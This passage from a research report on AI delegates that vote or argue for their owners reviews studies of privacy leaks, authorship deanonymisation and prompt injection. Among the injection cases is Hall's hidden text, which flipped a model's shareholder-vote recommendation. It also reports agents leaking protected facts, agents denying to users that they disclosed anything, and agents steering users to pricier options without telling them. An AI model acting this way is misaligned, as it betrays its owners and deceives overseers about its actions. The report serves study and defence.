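The researchers mainly reply that delegates are for decisions in which people would otherwise have no say. Low and Duys accept that much of the value of deliberation lies in the process, and that people could lose the skill of arguing things through. But they want to use delegates where bringing people together costs too much, not to replace anyone already taking part. Anthis and colleagues similarly call for delegates to amplify human input. They add that delegates could discuss a company's confidential information, though a delegate's owner could not then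 check the reasons for its decisions.

This answers the objection only if organisers keep the human processes they already have. A developer that now pays a thousand people to discuss its model's behaviour could find delegates cheaper and stop consulting people, and none of these trials tested whether that would happen. Cosmos Institute wants its next trial to compare decisions led by people, decisions made by delegates and confirmed by their owners, and a mixture of the two. Confirmation would give the nurse a chance to read what her delegate had agreed to, but she might approve it without reading it.

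## Studies of what delegates disclose and who can sway them

Differential privacy, secure multiparty computation and encrypted ballots protect a report only after the delegate has written it. By then the delegate has chosen which facts to mention about the person it represents and how to vote, and someone may have influenced both choices. Few researchers have tested disclosure or outside influence in delegates that report values, so most of the evidence comes from agents that send messages, book flights or browse the web.

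### What people would let an agent share

*It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 169 Americans about 60 situations in which somebody passes on private information, such as telling a mutual friend how a survivor of partner violence is doing. For each situation, participants judged nine versions of the message, which combined three levels of detail with three levels of identification, from "a friend of mine" to the friend's name. The researchers told about half the participants that a personal AI agent would send the message automatically.

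People were not significantly less willing overall to share information about themselves through an agent, but they became less accepting of the agent's message as it identified them more clearly, by name or other details. When they shared the information themselves, it mattered little how identifying the message was. The nurse might therefore let her delegate explain her view at length but object if it named her hospice.

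Her delegate would find it hard to guess where she draws the line. Two people in the same situation and role agreed on only 59% of the versions, and random answers would agree on about half. Even the same person's judgments in two situations matched only 64% of the time.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults how much they would delegate to an AI agent, using 45 tasks from nine areas of life. People were most willing to delegate travel and communication and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support, where 32% of answers gave the AI no part in the task. Worry about privacy was highest for mental health and personal finance. But once the researchers accounted for trust, expected savings and other factors, people who worried more about privacy wanted to delegate about as much as everyone else. Trust in the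 agent was the factor most strongly linked to delegation.

Privacy may still matter, because people who fear a leak may trust the agent less, and in the analysis this would show up as an effect of trust. The nine areas did not include politics or voting, and every participant had used AI before. Even so, owners who trust their delegates may well tell them things they would hate to see leaked.

### What agents give away

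*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks in simulated email, calendar, messaging and other applications. In one task, a recruiter asks the agent to update a hiring manager about a candidate, and the agent includes a confidential background check. The table shows how often some of the agents sent at least one protected fact to someone who should not have received it.

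| Model and the software running it | Leaked on the first run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates are much higher than one should expect in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote instructions that encourage an agent to include too much, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks on which a trial agent had leaked. The differences between kinds of information are more useful here. On average, the agents leaked credit card details in 17% of cases and personal preferences in 85%. Models are evidently better at protecting facts that look like secrets. A delegate mostly handles preferences, and one such as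 "wants the assistant to give no moral verdict" does not look like a secret.

Leaks are more likely in longer conversations. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a file of about 147 facts about an invented person and had the agents talk in pairs. Leakage rose up to threefold when conversations went from one turn to six. Agents that shared more of the facts a task required also shared more unnecessary ones. The agent that shared the most necessary facts passed on 46% of them and about 5% of those it should have withheld, while another passed on 25% and under 1%.

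That study used only open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, so its exact figures are a poor guide to current models. The trade-off would still be a problem in a deliberation, where a delegate can argue better if it draws on more of its owner's life. Wordier delegates also had more influence in the Google DeepMind trial, so an owner who wants influence may have to let the delegate disclose more.

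Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues (2025) found in an earlier benchmark, *PrivacyBench*, that assistants with access to a user's emails, chats and purchases leaked secrets in up to 27% of interactions. The three benchmarks count different things, so they do not show whether agents have become more discreet.

Users cannot rely on an agent's own account of what it disclosed. *AgentTell* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, recorded 4,663 sessions with a leak, and in 34.5% of them the agent told the user it had disclosed nothing personal. An agent can also leak information without writing anything, as when it reveals the user's religion by opening a particular congregation's registration page.

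A delegate's choices can also reveal the preferences stored in its memory. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, showed that an outsider can infer these preferences by giving an agent ordinary tasks and watching what it picks. If it suggests vegetarian restaurants and later vegetarian catering, though nobody mentioned diet, its memory probably records that the user is vegetarian. Filtering individual answers left much of this information recoverable, and stricter controls made the agent less useful.

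### Why an opinion can identify its author

A free-text opinion can identify its author through the facts in it and through the way it is written. Facts work by elimination. Suppose that one in 50 of the 10,000 owners works in a hospice. One in ten of those lives in the nurse's region, one in five of the remainder works nights, and one in four of those still left changed their mind about assisted dying after a parent's death. The number of owners who fit all four details is

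$$10{,}000\times\frac{1}{50}\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{5}\times\frac{1}{4}=1$$

Leaving out her name doesn't change this calculation. Her manager starts with a much shorter list, the staff of one hospice, and may need only one or two details to identify her.

Language models make the search cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify scientists from partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published. An AI interviewer had asked 125 scientists how they used AI in their work. The researchers gave details from 33 of these interviews to an agent with web search. They judged that it named the right person in nine cases and the wrong one in two, and it refused or gave up on the rest. In other experiments, a search cost between $1 and $4 per person.

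*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), which describes an earlier attack on the same interviews, notes that the script for another group in the project promised that nothing people shared would be "personally attributed" to them. A delegate's interview with its owner is similar to these interviews but covers more sensitive subjects.

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web search. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of 15,136 confidential reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, a list of possible reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public. The models' explanations cited both content and style. In one case Fable 5.2 relied on British spelling, a specialist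 argument about economic growth, and the reviewer's description of themselves as "primarily a wellbeing researcher".

Many of these reviewers had probably published enough for the model to have learned their habits in training. Fable 5.2 named the right account in all five attempts for only 0.4% of comments by Reddit users it rated as completely unfamiliar. A nurse who has published little is therefore fairly safe from a stranger who has only one text. But her manager may have years of her emails to compare that text with, which the models in this study did not have.

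Longer texts are also easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, while opinions on Habermolt are only two to four sentences long. A delegate also writes in its model's style instead of its owner's. This favours delegates, since models named the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of journal reviews that a detector had classed as AI-written. But Desai and colleagues found that rewriting a person's text with AI is only a partial defence, because clues in the content remain. The nurse can still be easy to find if her delegate hides how she writes but mentions her night shifts.

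### When an agent acts on what it infers

An agent may also use private information against its owner's wishes without telling anyone else. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Et Tu, Brute?* with 32 invented users, all called Alex. Each user's finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood took one of two possible values, and the 32 users covered every combination. An agent could look up a user's profile or read their emails before recommending five options from a fixed list of 200.

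The researchers ran about 325,000 trials with 13 models, covering flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance and doctoral programmes in computer science. In the basic version, every user made the same kind of request, with no mention of money. Eight models systematically recommended more expensive options to well-off users than to users in financial trouble. The table shows some results when agents could look up the full profile. The gap is the average price of the options recommended to well-off users minus the average for users in financial trouble. The effect size is that gap in standard deviations, averaged over the three subjects.

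| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 | 0.16 |

A wealthy traveller may prefer a better seat, so recommending a more expensive flight is not necessarily a disservice. Requests for the cheapest option were a clearer test. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to these with flights averaging $336 for wealthy users and $128 for the others, a gap of $208. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap shrank to about $20. The agents rarely mentioned that a cheaper flight was available. Setting a fixed price limit worked better than asking for the "cheapest" flight, and nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, though not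 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Whether withholding information helped depended on which information was withheld. Blocking the financial part of the profile almost eliminated the gap for flights, but blocking the employment part instead raised GPT-5.5's gap for insurance from $122 to $171. The researchers suspect the model relied more heavily on the remaining clues to the user's wealth.

The study does not show that a delegate would misreport its owner's values, because nobody voted, the users were invented, and a price gap does not measure fidelity. It is also not evidence that models favour the companies that make them, since no company had a stake in the choice. The closest parallel is a delegate that gives more weight to what it has inferred about its owner than to what she told it. For example, the nurse may have said plainly that the assistant should give no moral verdict, while her memory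 file mentions a devout family and a church choir. A delegate could conclude that someone like her would want religious guidance. This resembles the trustee role, except that she never chose it and it would not be visible in the published report.

The result for price limits suggests that an exact instruction, such as "vote against any answer that gives a moral verdict", may leave less room for inference than a general description of a person's outlook. This would be only a partial remedy, and nobody appears to have tested it on values.

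### Text written for the delegate

Other people can sway a delegate through the material it reads. Hall, the political scientist who led the Stanford class trial, describes an example in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 an account of his views on how companies should be run, then showed it a real shareholder proposal that asked Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. Claude recommended voting no, for the reasons he would have given. It changed its recommendation to yes after Hall added text that a model could read but a person could not see. The hidden text included a claim that major investors supported the proposal and an instruction for AI advisers to support it too.

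For the second attempt, Hall built an adviser that imitated ISS, one of the two firms that dominate advice on shareholder votes. It agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 real proposals and was much harder to sway than a model without ISS's rules. Still, it reversed its recommendation on a proposal about diversity reporting at Disney after Hall added a visible section that presented the subject as a priority for large investors but asked for nothing new.

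Hall concedes that such a section would look out of place in a real proposal, and says that newer models often detect hidden text and object to it. Measuring how often the trick works takes larger tests than a few tries by one person. Researchers call such planted instructions prompt injection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026, texts that had succeeded in a public contest worked less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. It also describes a swarm of AI agents that searches for new attacks, and warns that capable models may remain vulnerable to more sophisticated ones.

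An attack's success also depends on what the attacker wants. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares attempts to make an agent pursue a fixed goal with attempts to push it towards a wrong result on its current task. The second kind is closer to flipping a vote. The table gives success rates on one standard set of agent tasks.

| Model | Fixed goal, first try | Wrong result on the same task, first try | Wrong result within three tries |
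|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 6.2% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 13.7% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 16.4% | 32.2% |

On language-only tasks, which are more like reading and judging a proposal, the rate of wrong answers reached 19.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. So a model that looks nearly immune in one test can still be fairly easy to mislead in another. Older and smaller models are a greater risk. *INFUSE* (2026), which covers 19 models, mostly of that kind, reports that planted instructions compromised about 20% of attack runs.

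### One wording, many votes

Hall worries most about what happens when many people rely on the same few models. He imagines three systems that together control 80% of shareholder votes. Someone who wanted a proposal to pass could test drafts on those systems and submit the wording that worked best, instead of having to persuade millions of shareholders.

Suppose that 6,000 of 10,000 owners support a measure, and that half the owners on each side use delegates built on the same model. A wording that makes this model misreport 40% of its 3,000 supporters turns 1,200 yes votes into no votes, and the measure fails by 5,200 to 4,800 even if every other model reads the text correctly. A low average success rate is also less reassuring when the attacker can test drafts privately, since only the best draft has to work.

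Delegates with different memories might not all be swayed by the same wording, and the ISS imitation shows that detailed instructions can help. But Habermolt's delegates wrote similar opinions even when they had long memories, so differences between owners may offer limited protection. Hall notes that human advice on shareholder votes is also concentrated, with two firms holding over 90% of the market, and that people already phrase proposals to suit those firms.

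The developer writes the question and the candidate answers, so it is best placed to tune the wording, and it also has a direct interest in the result.

### Safeguards and their limits

Running the delegate on the owner's device keeps its memory away from the provider, as secure hardware is meant to do in a data centre. It doesn't limit what the delegate sends out or protect it from planted text in what it reads. A phone also limits the size of the model. Smaller models often leaked more than larger ones in the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied, and two small models had the highest attack rates in *INFUSE*.

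A delegate could instead use only the part of its memory that is relevant to the question. Sharma and colleagues mention an earlier design, AirGapAgent, that restricts what a model receives in this way. The relevant facts are easy to pick out for a restaurant booking, but for a question about assisted dying they could include the nurse's job, faith, family and health, which is most of what she would want to protect.

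Owners could review each report before it goes out, as some of Wheeler and colleagues' participants asked to do, but they might miss harmful disclosures. *It's My Agent, Not Me* cites research in which people with positive attitudes towards AI missed such disclosures in an agent's drafts. On Habermolt, few owners ever revised an opinion, and owners asked to approve twenty reports a month would probably approve each one quickly.

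Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, try to reduce how often a system must ask its owner about sharing data. Their system, ARIEL, checks whether an earlier decision by the owner logically settles a new request, and asks her only if none does. For example, an owner who agreed to give a bank her full social security number to open an account would presumably agree to give it part of the number for the same purpose. On data about smart homes and education, ARIEL cut errors in recognising requests that people would approve by up to 41%, compared with showing a language model their past decisions.

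The method assumes that nobody designs a request to trick the agent. It also needs some ranking by sensitivity, and values often have none. The nurse may let her delegate mention her job in a debate on night shifts but not in one on assisted dying.

Hall wants to counter loaded wording with tools that warn owners when a small change in phrasing would reverse their delegate's answer. A delegate could answer several versions of a question and alert its owner if the answers differ. He has not tested this, and the alerts could be frequent. Some models in the Brazilian experiment were so sensitive to the order of the proposals that an owner would get about six alerts for every twenty questions. An owner who gets an alert also wouldn't know which wording is fair, and their own answer may also depend on the wording. Hall also suggests instructing delegates to ignore claims about who supports a proposal,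 offering models with different political leanings, and treating AI as one adviser among several instead of letting it vote alone. The last of these would lose much of the time that delegates are supposed to save.

The law could also impose a duty of loyalty on providers, like the one lawyers owe their clients. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries" with obligations to those people. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, whose interests may conflict with users'. A duty of loyalty would be most useful against a provider that deliberately biased its delegates' votes. It would be harder to apply to the steering that Priyanshu and colleagues found, because nobody had instructed the agents to do it. An owner would also have to notice the problem and show that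 it harmed her, which is difficult when the evidence is one wrong vote among thousands and the system hides how each delegate voted.
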